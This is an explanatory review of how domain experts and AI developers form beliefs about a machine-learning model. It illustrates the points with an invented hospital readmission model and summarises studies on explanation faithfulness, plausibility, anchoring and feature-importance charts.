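# Measuring the gap between domain experts' and AI experts' mental models of an AI system

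## What a mental model of an AI system is, and which gap is meant

A mental model is the set of beliefs a person uses to explain and predict what a system does. Anyone who works with an artificial intelligence (AI) system forms one, even if nobody has taught them how the system works. Two groups matter when an organisation reviews such a system. Domain experts are specialists, such as radiologists or lawyers, who work in the field where the system is used but did not build it. AI experts are trained in machine learning, which means fitting a program to data instead of writing its rules by hand. An AI expert who built the system under review is its developer. The group gap is the difference between the two groups' beliefs about the same system.

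The gap matters because reviewers approve or object to a system based on what they think it is doing. A physician who thinks a model relies on kidney function will look for its errors in different patients than one who thinks it relies on age. Developers use their own beliefs about the system to choose what to test and what to tell reviewers. Measuring the gap takes care because a questionnaire can easily pick up differences about something else, such as patients or the kind of explanation people want.

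In an invented example, a hospital wants to know which patients are likely to return within 30 days of discharge. Its data scientists build a model from past patients' records, and its physicians, who had no part in building it, review it. The model uses five input features, or pieces of information about each patient: number of prior admissions, ward code, age, creatinine (a blood measurement that reflects kidney function) and white-cell count (which often rises with infection). From these it computes a risk score between 0 and 100%. It is a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, because it flags patients whose score passes a cut-off. The ward code is an administrative label for the unit that discharged the patient and has no physiological meaning. It can still help predict who returns, because wards treat different kinds of patients.

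### Predicting a system and knowing how it works

Kenneth Craik, a Scottish psychologist, proposed in 1943 that the mind builds small-scale models of reality and runs them faster than real time, so that a person can anticipate what will happen before deciding what to do. According to the paper *Reasoning about possibilities*, Craik required only that such a model have the same input-output relations as the real thing. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of gears and shafts that forecasts tides although nothing in it resembles the earth, the moon or the sea. Philip Johnson-Laird, whose book *Mental Models* came out in 1983, also wanted the model's structure to match that of the situation as far as possible.

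Johnson-Laird was mainly concerned with reasoning. Gentner (2002), in *Mental Models, Psychology of*, distinguishes Johnson-Laird's mental models, which are temporary representations that people form in working memory for an immediate task, from the lasting knowledge of a domain that other psychologists study under the same name. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop proposal, cite Johnson-Laird for the term but describe something closer to lasting knowledge, a representation that people build by interacting with a system and that prior knowledge and expectations shape. They also criticize researchers for using the term interchangeably with related ones such as "folk theory" and "sensemaking".

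Early research on software users also distinguished using a program from understanding it. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a US National Academies report, points out that many users rely on memorised command sequences, with no theory of what the commands do internally. The report reserves the term "mental model" for knowledge of the system's components, how they relate, and what happens inside the system when the user acts. A user with such a model can "run" it on trial inputs and observe the result. *Mental models*, a set of UC Irvine course notes, applies the term more widely and divides mental models into functional ones, which are good for everyday use, and structural ones, which help when something breaks down but are hard to acquire from use alone.

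With a machine-learning model, a person can have either kind of knowledge without the other. A data scientist may know the readmission model's algorithm and training data but be unable to say whether a 60-year-old with four prior admissions scores above a 75-year-old with one. A discharge nurse who has seen a few hundred scores may guess right most of the time without knowing the algorithm. Like the tide predictor, the nurse's mental model gets the input-output relations roughly right but captures none of the actual mechanism. A study that reports "understanding" therefore has to state which of the two it measured.

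It also has to state whose account serves as the standard. According to AURA Lab's *Mental models*, Donald Norman, who applied the idea to the design of computers and household products, distinguished in 1983 between the target system, a conceptual model of it and the user's mental model. His better-known scheme, which his essay *Design as Communication* restates, consists of the designer's model, the user's model and the "system image", which is whatever the product conveys. In that scheme the designer's model is the standard, and people must share it to use the product successfully. This is reasonable for a thermostat, because an engineer decided how it works and can therefore settle whether a user's model is right. For example, Gentner describes householders who thought that a higher setting makes the furnace work harder, when in most household systems it only sets the temperature at which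 the furnace stops.

Developers of a machine-learning model choose the data and the training procedure, but the fitting process determines how the inputs combine. Rinta-Kahila, Asadi Someh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability*, repeat a warning from earlier work that the logic of some advanced algorithms is inaccessible even to their developers. Norman's 1983 scheme arguably suits this case better than his later one because it separates the target system from everyone's account of it. Under the 1983 scheme, the developer's account is also a mental model, which is probably well informed about where the ward codes came from but needs testing as much as the physician's does.

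### Beliefs about patients, beliefs about the model, and wishes

A physician who tells an interviewer that "creatinine matters" may be expressing a belief about the domain, that patients with poor kidney function come back more often. Or the physician may mean that creatinine affects this model's output, so the score changes if creatinine rises and the other four inputs stay the same. Either belief can be true while the other is false. If prior admissions already provide most of the predictive information in creatinine, the fitted model might nearly ignore creatinine even though it matters a great deal for patients. The ward code could change the score a lot even if no physician thinks that a ward code makes people ill.

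*Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration* (Holstein and Satzger, 2025) includes this separation in its framework, which distinguishes a person's mental model of the domain from their mental model of how the AI system processes information. The framework also includes awareness of where one's own abilities complement the system's. In the paper's example, an engineer's system flags an anomaly in a manufacturing process. She recognises that the system has reacted to a sudden drop in temperature followed by a gradual rise, which is a belief about the system. She also knows that somebody most likely opened the windows in winter, which is a belief about the factory, and she dismisses the alert. If researchers asked her only whether the temperature drop was important, they could not tell whether her answer was about the system or the factory.

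The group gap does not include differences in what people want an explanation to show, though these differences are useful to whoever designs the screen. Someone who says "I would want to see creatinine in the explanation" is stating a preference about the display, and may believe that the model ignores creatinine or have no view on the matter. Physicians and data scientists could want very different explanations and still agree entirely on what the model does.

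The confusion often starts with the respondent. A physician who has never tested the model may answer by projection, assuming that the model judges a case as the physician would. A question about the model then yields an answer about patients. Wording can reduce the problem. "How important is creatinine?" could refer to the model or to patients, whereas "If this patient's creatinine doubled and nothing else changed, what would happen to the score?" is at least clearly about the model.

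Elicitation is any procedure that puts a person's beliefs into a form others can examine. Sanchez and colleagues list interviews, thinking aloud, drawing and card sorting among the methods in use, each with its own assumptions about what a mental model is. They also list the prediction test, in which people predict an AI model's outputs on given cases and researchers score the predictions against the real outputs. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), consider such tests promising for studying mental models when interviews follow them.

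### Explanations, and two ways to judge them

Both groups often form their beliefs partly from explanations of the model that other software produces. A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to an output, e.g., plus 12 percentage points for prior admissions and minus 3 for age. Shapley values are one kind of attribution, which averages an input's contribution over every order in which one could add the inputs. For images, a saliency map similarly colours the regions that most affected the output, so that a radiologist sees a bright patch over part of a scan. A counterfactual explanation names a change to the inputs that would have changed the result, e.g., the model would not have flagged this patient if they had had two prior admissions instead of four.

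Some explanations cover a single output and others the whole model. In *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2021) follow earlier work in calling these local and global, and note that many local techniques do not carry over to the whole model. A physician who sees from a local explanation that creatinine raised one patient's score may conclude that it raises everyone's, which the explanation does not support.

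Merry and colleagues also discuss a common definition of an explanation as a proxy for the decision-maker that is accurate and comprehensible to humans. Accuracy here means faithfulness, or how well the explanation matches what the model actually computes. Plausibility is how well the explanation fits what a person already believes about the domain. A chart with creatinine at the top will seem plausible to most kidney specialists whether or not the model uses creatinine. A faithful chart with the ward code at the top may look like a bug to them. Holstein and Satzger warn that explanations which do not accurately reflect the system's processing may leave people with distorted mental models. Such an explanation is harder to catch when it is plausible, because the reader has no reason to check it.

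### Three comparisons

The group gap is the difference between domain experts' and AI experts' beliefs about the model. A Zurich study in intensive care covered both groups. Comparing either group with the model itself requires a reference account, a description of what the model does based on tests rather than opinion. To build one in the readmission example, someone could raise creatinine in a few thousand patient records, leave the other inputs unchanged, rerun the model and record how the scores change. A group's error is the difference between its beliefs and this account. Each question therefore has three quantities: the group gap, the domain experts' error and the AI experts' error.

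Suppose researchers ask both groups how many percentage points the score rises, on average, when creatinine goes from 1 to 3 mg/dL. The table gives four invented outcomes.

| Physicians' answer | Data scientists' answer | Rise found by testing the model | Group gap | Physicians' error | Data scientists' error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
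| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The gap is 8 points in three of the rows, but the error is divided differently between the groups in each. If P is the physicians' answer, D is the data scientists' answer and M is the tested value, then |P − D| cannot exceed |P − M| + |D − M|. When the gap is 8, the two errors therefore add up to at least 8, so at least one group is off by 4 points or more, but the gap does not show which. When the gap is zero, both groups have the same error, which can be of any size.

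Psychology has many cases like the last row. Gentner reports that when researchers ask college students what path a ball takes after being whirled on a string and released, a fair proportion say it continues in a curve, including some who have studied physics for several years. The ball in fact leaves in a straight line. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant also shared an error. They took high coolant pressure as a sign of too much coolant and pumped large amounts out, but the level was dangerously low and the pressure came from coolant turning to steam. Gentner suggests that they might have acted differently if they had thought of this explanation. A second opinion from someone with the same mental model would presumably have confirmed the mistake.

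If the physicians reached their answer by watching scores for months and the data scientists reached theirs by running tests, their agreement is some evidence that the answer is right, because the two methods are unlikely to lead to the same error. If both groups took the answer from the same attribution chart, their agreement shows little more than an ability to read the chart.

Two groups' mental models can also differ while each is right about a different part of the system. Gentner reports that some people picture electric current as water in a pipe and others as a crowd moving through a hall with gates. When predicting the behaviour of simple circuits, people with the water picture did better on combinations of batteries, and people with the crowd picture did better on combinations of resistors. Physicians and data scientists might differ in the same way on the five inputs, with one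 group more accurate about creatinine and the other about the ward code. A single overall figure for the gap would hide this.

### Disagreeing with a model without misunderstanding it

The tests that produce a reference account show what the model does, not whether it is right about patients. On that second question, an older literature on decision support (software that recommends business decisions) is both helpful and a source of confusion. In *How Feedback Can Improve Managerial Evaluations of Model-based Marketing Decision Support Systems*, Kayande, de Bruyn and colleagues (2006) asked why marketing managers think poorly of tools that perform well. They compared three things: the manager's mental model, the model inside the tool, and the unknown "true model" that generates the data in the real world. There is a gap between each pair. For example, one tool picks customers for a mailing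 based on how recently and how often they have bought, and how much they have spent. A manager may weight these factors differently from the tool, and both sets of weights may differ from how customers actually behave.

In this framework, however, a mental model is a person's belief about customers, specifically about the relative importance of the things that drive the market. A manager who knew the tool's weights exactly but thought them wrong could still show a wide gap between mental model and tool. The framework therefore measures disagreement with the tool, and misunderstanding the tool is only one possible cause of that disagreement.

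The remedy also assumes, as the 2006 report states openly, that the tool is close to reality, and much closer than the manager. If that holds, a manager who moves towards the tool moves towards the truth. Kayande, de Bruyn and colleagues (2009), in *How Incorporating Feedback Mechanisms in a DSS Affects DSS Evaluations*, likewise sought to align decision makers' mental models with the model in the system. Where the assumption fails, people learn the model's mistakes. Suppose the hospital reorganised its wards last year and the readmission model still scores patients by the old pattern. A physician who adopted the model's predictions about which patients return would know less about them than before.

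Rinta-Kahila and colleagues apply the three gaps to AI, but the meaning shifts. They define the user's mental model as how the user understands reality, yet describe the gap between user and AI model as the user's failure to understand the model's logic. A user can understand that logic and still see reality differently. For example, a physician may correctly see that the ward code drives the score, agree with the data scientists that it does, and object that it should not. On that point, her error against the reference and the group gap are both zero, but her understanding of patients still differs greatly from how the model represents them, and explaining how the model works will not answer her objection.

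## How domain experts form beliefs about a model

A physician who reviews the readmission model usually cannot read its code or run tests on it. She infers what the model responds to from her knowledge of patients, her experience with earlier tools, and what the developers chose to show her. This is typically some scored cases, an explanation for each, and an overall accuracy figure. She may change her mind as she sees more cases.

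Four mechanisms affect what a domain expert believes about a model. She may assume the model judges cases as she would, trust an explanation because it is plausible, mistake a correlation for a cause, or let the first few cases influence how she interprets the rest. Researchers have studied some of these mechanisms much more than others, and often with students instead of domain experts.

### What a reviewer brings

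Some expectations come from earlier tools. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 doctors and nurses from Australian intensive care units. Eleven had used decision-support software, none of it driven by AI, and the other three worked with paper charts. Simple rule-based scores were still common in their units. Such scores typically add fixed points for each abnormal reading, so a clinician can calculate them by hand. Someone used to them might expect the readmission model to add the same amount for high creatinine in every patient, even though the amount could depend on age or ward. The interviews did not test this guess.

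When a reviewer knows nothing specific about a model, projection can fill the gap. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, developed this idea into a mathematical theory of how people read saliency maps. Before seeing any explanation, according to the theory, people expect the AI to classify an image as they would. When they see a map, they compare it with the maps they would have drawn themselves to justify each possible answer, and they shift towards the answer whose map it resembles more. With two possible answers, the theory reduces to this:

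odds after seeing the map = odds before × exp[λ(s₁ − s₂)]

s₁ is the similarity between the map on the screen and the one the person would draw for the first answer, and s₂ is the same for the second answer. Similarity is 1 when two maps highlight the same pixels in the same proportions and 0 when they share no highlighted pixels. The researchers fit λ to the data, and a larger λ gives similarity more weight.

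Suppose a radiologist is 80% sure that a model will label a chest X-ray as pneumonia rather than pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse). Her odds are 4 to 1. The saliency map then highlights the outer edge of the lung, where she would look for a pneumothorax. The map has a similarity of 0.2 to her own pneumonia map and 0.6 to her pneumothorax map. If λ is 4, her odds fall to 4 × exp(−1.6), or about 0.8 to 1, so she now thinks there is about a 45% chance that the model will choose pneumonia.

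If the bright patch covers something no radiologist would highlight, such as a text label in the corner of the X-ray, the map resembles neither of hers. Both similarities are then near zero, so the formula leaves her prediction unchanged. She may well conclude that the model reads labels, but she doesn't know which answer a label leads it to give.

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 ordinary photographs. For each photograph, participants saw two labels, one correct, and guessed which one an image classifier had chosen. Forty-one people guessed without an explanation, and another 46 saw a saliency map. Separate groups drew the regions they thought mattered for each label. Without an explanation, participants guessed that the classifier had chosen the correct label in 73% of trials, although it had done so on only 30 of the 89 images. Maps made guesses about 14 percentage points more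 accurate on images that the classifier got wrong and slightly less accurate on the rest. The maps made guesses less accurate on 33 images. Across images, the accuracy that the theory predicted for people's guesses correlated at 0.86 with their actual accuracy.

The 73% is weaker evidence for projection than it looks. The photographs were easy for people, so someone who thinks "the AI sees what I see" gives the same answers as someone who thinks "the AI is usually right". The theory's starting odds also came directly from the answers of the group without explanations, so the correlation supports the comparison of maps more than it supports projection. The study did not recruit specialists. Mueller and colleagues caution that researchers often generalise from simple laboratory tasks to complex systems, and guessing between a toaster and a quill is much simpler than reviewing a medical model.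 Researchers could test for projection in domain experts by using cases on which the experts disagree. If experts project, two physicians who disagree about a patient should also disagree about what the model will predict.

### Judging an explanation by its fit

A reviewer can learn from an accuracy figure how often a model is right, but not which inputs it uses. Explanations are supposed to show this, and the reviewer has to decide how far to believe them. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (*Is Ignorance Bliss?*, 2023) tested what this decision depends on. They recruited 22 computer science students and 22 doctors, and varied an explanation's faithfulness to the model separately from its alignment, their term for how well it fits established knowledge of the subject.

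Participants judged four images in each of three tasks. They first classified each image themselves, then saw a highlighted region and an "F-score" and chose one of five answers from "reject the model" to "recommend the model", which the researchers coded from −2 to 2. The F-score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how faithful an explanation is to the model. Such a score is the share of many slightly altered versions of a case for which the explanation and the model give the same or nearly the same output. The four images covered every combination of a very high or very low F-score (such as 0.95 or 0.05) with a highlight on a relevant or an irrelevant part of the image. The models were fictional. The researchers drew the highlights by hand and told participants that every model was 97% accurate and that each image came from a different model.

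The tasks differed in who knew the subject. In the first, participants had to tell male from female monarch butterflies, and the researchers taught the students how to do this but not the doctors. In the second, they taught both groups to tell monarchs from viceroys, a similar-looking species. In the third, participants had to tell pneumonia from pneumothorax on chest X-rays, and the researchers taught neither group because the doctors already knew how. The table shows how much each property of the explanation raised the average trust score in the first and third tasks. Asterisks mark results the paper reports as statistically significant.

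| Task and group | Effect of fit when the F-score is high | Effect of fit when the F-score is low | Effect of a high F-score when the highlight fits | Effect of a high F-score when it does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly sex, students (taught) | 1.5* | 1.05* | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Butterfly sex, doctors (not taught) | −0.1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.8* |
| X-rays, doctors | 1.81* | 1.11* | 0.82 | 0.11 |
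| X-rays, students | 0.23 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.09 |

On X-rays, the doctors' trust rose with fit. The same was true of students who had just learned to tell male butterflies from female ones. In the second task, when both groups had had the lesson, fit raised trust by 0.95 to 1.63 points. The pattern therefore seems to come from knowing the subject rather than from anything specific to medicine.

The paper also concludes that laypeople go by faithfulness, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Only one of the four tests of the F-score's effect on laypeople reached significance, and that was for doctors looking at butterflies. For students looking at X-rays, nothing had a significant effect. The paper also gives the significance threshold as 0.0001, but 0.05 divided by its 36 tests is about 0.0014, and the asterisks match 0.0014. It describes keeping only those laypeople who misclassified all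 four images, which few people would do by guessing. The reported p-values imply that at least 20 of the 22 remained, so the filter was probably looser.

Han and colleagues measured trust, and whether a highlight's fit is a good reason for trust depends on the F-score. When the score is high, a highlight on an irrelevant region is good evidence that the model uses that region, so a doctor has good reason to reject the model. When the score is 0.05, the highlight is almost no evidence of how the model works, so its fit should hardly matter, yet it still changed the doctors' trust by 1.11 points. The effect was larger at a high score, 1.81 points, so the doctors may have discounted the unfaithful explanations somewhat, though the study did not test this. The researchers had devised the F-score themselves, so doctors were weighing an unfamiliar number against anatomy they had studied for years.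 One doctor wrote that the heat maps mattered more than "any F value stats". A more familiar measure might have had more effect.

A smaller study shows how plausible explanations can affect experts when the model is wrong. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, gave six radiologists 36 images of lung nodules, with a model's rating of how likely each nodule was to be cancerous. In a third of the cases, the radiologists saw only the rating. In another third, they also saw scores for features that radiologists use, such as the nodule's roundness or the sharpness of its edge. In the rest, they saw the rating, the scores and example images. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was wrong in half of them.

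The radiologists found the explanations helpful because the explanations reflected how radiologists reach a diagnosis. When the model was right, their diagnoses improved as the explanations became fuller, but when it was wrong, the fullest explanations made their diagnoses worse, and their confidence in the model tended to rise with the amount of explanation. The study included only six radiologists, and Gallée and colleagues acknowledge that showing them single slices instead of the three-dimensional scans they normally use may have made them easier to sway. Still, an explanation in a radiologist's own terms probably makes a wrong answer more convincing, because each step resembles what a colleague would say.

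### Reading causes into correlations

Even a faithful explanation can mislead someone who takes it to describe causes. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, point out that AI models typically link data to predictions through correlations, whereas people tend to understand scientific models in terms of cause and effect. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), drawing on social science research, describes understanding the cause as a primary criterion people use to judge explanations.

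Suppose an attribution chart for the readmission model shows that one patient's white-cell count added 6 percentage points to the score. The physician may infer that the patient has an infection and that the model has detected it. But the model has only the count, with no information about drugs. Steroids can also raise the count, and a patient on steroids with the same five inputs would get the same score. If the physician believed the model was detecting infection, she would expect that patient's score to be lower. She would make a different mistake if she concluded that bringing the count down would keep the patient out of hospital. Lowering the count may lower the score without changing anything that brings people back.

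There is less evidence for this mechanism than for judging by plausibility. Kelly and colleagues cite earlier research in which users trusted a recommender system more when they could understand its explanations in causal terms. This suggests that people want causal explanations, but it does not show how often clinicians infer a cause when the model has found only a correlation.

### First cases and later ones

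Beliefs about a model also depend on the order in which people see the evidence. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) had 110 university students use a system that searches cooking videos for actions and objects. The students used it to check whether kitchen staff were following rules, such as a limit on how many days a week they use pineapples. The system recognised some items reliably and others badly. Half the students started with rules that exposed its strengths, and the other half started with rules that exposed its weaknesses. Some students in each half also saw explanations.

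Students who saw the system's strengths first made more mistakes about the rules than those who saw its weaknesses first, probably because they relied on the system too much. Those who saw the weaknesses first underestimated how well the system recognised the items it was good at, and were less confident in those estimates. The order made no significant difference to how well students judged the system's weak points.

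The students also predicted whether the system would match 12 video frames to a query. They were right about 60% of the time with or without explanations, compared with 50% for random guessing, but explanations made them more confident. If physicians reacted the same way, a hospital that added explanations would find that physicians rated their understanding of the model more highly, even if they could predict its scores no better than before.

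Anyone who watched the videos in this study could see the system's mistakes, but in specialist work a reviewer has to recognise an error before it can affect their opinion of the system. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) compared novices with people who had at least a year of university coursework in entomology. Everyone saw the same 40 photographs of insects and related animals, each with a label that supposedly came from an AI system. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. Half the participants saw all the correct labels first, and the rest saw all the wrong ones first. After every five photographs, they rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

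Trained participants who saw the errors first had lower average trust than each of the other three groups. This alone does not establish anchoring. Someone who tracked the proportion of correct labels would go from 100% down to 47.5% in one order and from 0% up to 47.5% in the other, so their average rating over the session would differ widely between the two. The changes over time are better evidence. That person's rating would move by a similar amount in either order, but trained participants who saw correct labels first changed their trust much more than those who saw errors first. Early errors apparently left an impression that 19 correct labels in a row did not undo. However, it was reasonable to end with low trust in a system that was wrong more than half the time.

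The novices' trust stayed comparatively high in both orders, which Nourani and colleagues attribute to the novices not knowing enough to detect errors. The same contrast might appear within one group of reviewers at a hospital. If a kidney patient among the first ten cases received a strange score, kidney specialists would notice and remember it, while other physicians might miss it.

Another effect, also called anchoring, works differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, participants' estimates shifted towards the AI's suggestion, and shifted more under time pressure. This kind of anchoring affects a pathologist's judgement of a particular tissue sample, and it can happen without the pathologist having formed any view of how the system produced its estimate.

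Explanations may matter less as experts gain experience with a model. The intensive care clinicians whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed thought explanations were important for establishing trust in a new tool, but less important once they had seen it work. The Danish clinicians whom Kelly and colleagues interviewed wanted continuing data on the model's performance to maintain their trust. Seeing a model work and tracking its performance can both correct a reviewer's view of how often it is right, but they do much less to correct a false belief about what information it uses. For example, if few of her patients take steroids, a physician who thinks the readmission model detects infections could see hundreds of scores without finding one that contradicts her belief.

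### What surveys and interviews record

When asked what they think of AI, specialists sometimes describe a particular model, but more often they say what they wish AI would do. Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 residents (doctors still training in radiology). About half of the 46 had no significant experience with machine learning. The table compares the residents with the roughly 14 senior radiologists, who had more than ten years of experience.

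| Answer | Residents | Senior radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| A model is explainable if it focuses on relevant image features | 70% | 86% |
| A model is explainable if it provides heat maps | 65% | 79% |
| A model is explainable if it uses radiology's standard scoring systems | 0% | 86% |
| Bias in the data or training is a major concern | 45% | 86% |

A standard scoring system here means something like BI-RADS, which radiologists use to report findings in breast imaging. About 12 of the 14 seniors chose this item and none of the 20 residents did, which is a large difference even with so few people. Seniors may want the model's output in the terms they already use in their reports, but the survey does not establish why the groups differed.

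The first three rows record wishes about what a model should provide, and the fourth records a worry about models in general. The survey also covered some beliefs. Half of the seniors thought an explainable model could better reveal bias and the other half were unsure, but this is a belief about explanations in general, not about a model they had used. When asked what they would do if a model contradicted their diagnosis, sixteen residents and ten seniors said they would study its explanations, many seniors would also consult colleagues or the literature, and only three people would not trust the model's diagnosis at all. These answers describe intentions, and some of the survey answers are in tension. Forty-two of the 46 respondents called explainability a precondition for trust, yet most also said that a model without it could enter their workflow if it consistently performed as well as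 radiologists.

Rahman and colleagues interviewed clinicians about a more specific tool, which predicts up to eight hours ahead that a patient's condition will trigger a hospital warning score. In one scenario, two explanation methods each listed three factors behind the same correct alert. One method's top factor was the vital sign that had set off the warning, which the other method did not list at all. The clinicians did not much mind such disagreements as long as the alert was accurate. That is sensible for someone deciding whether to check on a patient, but the researchers had chosen cases in which the alert was right, and clinicians on the ward don't know that yet. The answers also give little evidence of what the clinicians thought the model was using. If they don't care which list is right, they may not have a belief about it to measure.

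Kelly and colleagues came closer to recording beliefs about a particular model. They interviewed clinical psychologists at an online clinic in Denmark, who thought aloud while trying out a model on invented patient records. The model uses questionnaires to estimate the probability that a patient needs treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. The psychologists first made sense of the model, then weighed the risks, and then decided whether to rely on it and under what conditions. They were willing to rely on it for low-risk work, such as screening patients before an interview.

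Displaying the evidence for and against each prediction helped because it mirrored clinical reasoning. This was a reaction to a real explanation of a real model, but it does not establish that the model weighs evidence as a psychologist would. Establishing that requires a comparison with the model's outputs, such as the test in which radiologists predicted a pneumothorax classifier's outputs. Kelly and colleagues instead looked for themes in how trust forms.

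### Domain experts as auditors

Some audits use specialists but depend less on their beliefs about the model. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers*, examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless spots that look like it. For each classifier, a generative model produced counterfactual images, altered versions of a skin photograph that the classifier labels differently. Dermatologists then described what had changed.

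This division of work is sensible because the dermatologists do not have to guess which features the classifier uses. Software has already found a change to the image that flips the classifier's answer. The dermatologists describe that change in medical terms, where an engineer might see only that one image is browner, and judge whether it ought to matter. Some of the changes were in the pigment patterns of the spot, which dermatologists also use. Others were in the texture of the surrounding skin or the colour balance of the photograph, which should have no bearing on the diagnosis.

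If the generated image in such a pair has both a darker spot and a warmer colour balance, a dermatologist cannot tell which change flipped the classifier's answer, or whether it took both. To find out, someone has to change the colour balance alone and rerun the classifier. The comparison also misses changes too subtle for a person to see and any that the generative model cannot draw. A change that flips the answer in a generated image may also be rare in real clinic photographs, so the pairs do not show how often it causes the classifier to make mistakes.

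According to Stanford HAI, the approach also suits radiology and pathology. Radiologists might not ask for it, though, because counterfactual explanations were the least popular option in the survey by Ketabi and colleagues, with 33% choosing them. The explanations specialists prefer may therefore be a poor guide to which ones would help them find a model's faults.

Han and colleagues describe the doctors' reliance on fit in their experiment as a cognitive bias. That is fair where the doctors trusted a highlight that had almost nothing to do with the model. But the same knowledge that made them respond to fit also lets a dermatologist object when a classifier's answer changes with the colour balance. The dermatologists in the audit were reacting to something the model did, because it had given different answers to the two images. The doctors in the experiment had only a low F-score as a sign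 that a highlight was unreliable.

Specialists are therefore likely to be better at catching some faults than others. They tend to question an explanation that looks strange, which may lead them to a real defect if the explanation is faithful, but they usually don't check one that looks plausible. Domain knowledge can also lead them to raise false alarms, as when a physician sees the ward code at the top of a faithful chart and mistakes it for a bug. Whether the model should use the code depends partly on whether the wards will keep treating the same kinds of patients, and the hospital's managers may know more about that than the physician or the data scientists.

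## What AI experts believe, and how to check it against the model

The data scientists who built the readmission model know things about it that no physician could work out from its scores, because they chose the algorithm, the five inputs, the years of records to use, and what to enter when a patient had no creatinine reading. But they did not set the weight for the ward code themselves. To learn how much the ward code moves the score, they have to examine the finished model as an outsider would, often with the same attribution charts that the physicians see. Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues observed in *What Did My AI Learn?* that no general theory described how people make sense of what their models have learned, and they proposed a framework.

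### What data scientists see in a chart

Even first-hand knowledge of the data can have gaps. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems they often met when building models. Five of the six themes concerned the data, such as missing values that had been badly filled in. The researchers then planted such problems in US census records from 1994, trained models on the records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and watched 11 data scientists explore the result.

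Each participant had one of two tools and a printed tutorial. Five used SHAP, a popular software package that computes Shapley values. Six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input, so anyone can see from the age curve how the prediction changes with age.

| Problem | What the researchers asked | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of high earners had the average age, 38, in place of their own | How age relates to income | 4 of 11 |
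| Federal employees appeared under three different names | How type of employer relates to income | 1 of 11 |
| Two inputs both recorded education | How each relates to income | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours came in arbitrary bands | How hours relate to income | 3 of 11 |
| The data dated from 1994 | Whether the model would work on current data | 10 of 11 |
| A few wrong predictions are a poor guide to improving a model | How to improve accuracy, given 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

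Most participants noticed the last two problems, which the researchers had asked about almost directly. For the other four, they had to spot something odd in a chart, and most did not, even though the question named the input to look at. The false ages had also affected the model, whose predictions jumped at age 38, so seven of the 11 participants missed something real about how the model treated age. Everyone used a tool, so the counts do not show whether the tools helped.

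The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few participants in the study could accurately describe what the charts showed, and participants tended to favour deploying a model even when they had noticed something suspicious about it. They did so even when the explanations had been manipulated to make no sense, although more experienced data scientists were less prone to this.

More recent work suggests that experience changes which mistakes people make more than it reduces them. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, gave 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists records of the Titanic's passengers, a model that predicted who survived, and SHAP charts of the model. The novices answered 80.9% of ten multiple-choice questions correctly and the experts 74.2%. That difference is smaller than its standard error, which works out at about 7 percentage points, so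 it could easily be chance. Both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7. The questions tested how well people interpreted explanations of the model, so a high score may show little more than skill at reading SHAP charts. All the participants were 30 or younger, and the "experts" qualified mainly through a test of AI literacy.

The groups differed more in how they worked. Novices treated SHAP's output as the truth about the model. One recalled a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive, while another concluded from a chart that women were. The first had probably misread the chart, since women survived at much higher rates. Experts were more sceptical, comparing the charts with what they already knew and often writing their own code instead. But when a chart looked strange, apparently because the model had overfitted to a few unusual passengers, several experts blamed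 SHAP, and only two recognised that the problem was in the data or the model.

Simpler charts may help a little. In two experiments with 546 participants, Collaris, Liang and Willemsen found that people did as well with plain bar charts as with waterfall charts, which show each input's contribution as a step up or down towards the prediction. People seemed to do worse with force plots, a standard SHAP display that sets the contributions raising the prediction against those lowering it. Participants' skills and experience made no difference to these results.

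### Several meanings of "importance"

Someone can read a chart's numbers correctly and still misunderstand what they measure. Dennis Collaris and Hilde Weerts of Eindhoven University of Technology investigated this in a 2022 study, which they discuss in Cursor's *Data scientists don’t always ask questions persistently enough*. Data scientists use the term "feature importance" for two kinds of measurement. A gradient-based method changes an input very slightly and records how the prediction changes. An ablation-based method simulates removing the input by replacing its value with many others, then averages the change in the prediction.

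The small-change and ablation methods can give very different importance values for the same patient. Suppose the readmission score jumps by 15 points once a patient has three prior admissions, and the number of admissions has no other effect. For a patient with five, one admission more or fewer changes nothing, so a small-change method gives an importance of zero. If the ablation method substitutes the numbers of randomly chosen patients, 80% of whom have fewer than three, the score falls by 15 points in 80% of the substitutions, for an average importance of 12 points. Both figures are correct, but a data scientist who takes the 12 as the effect of one more admission is wrong about the model.

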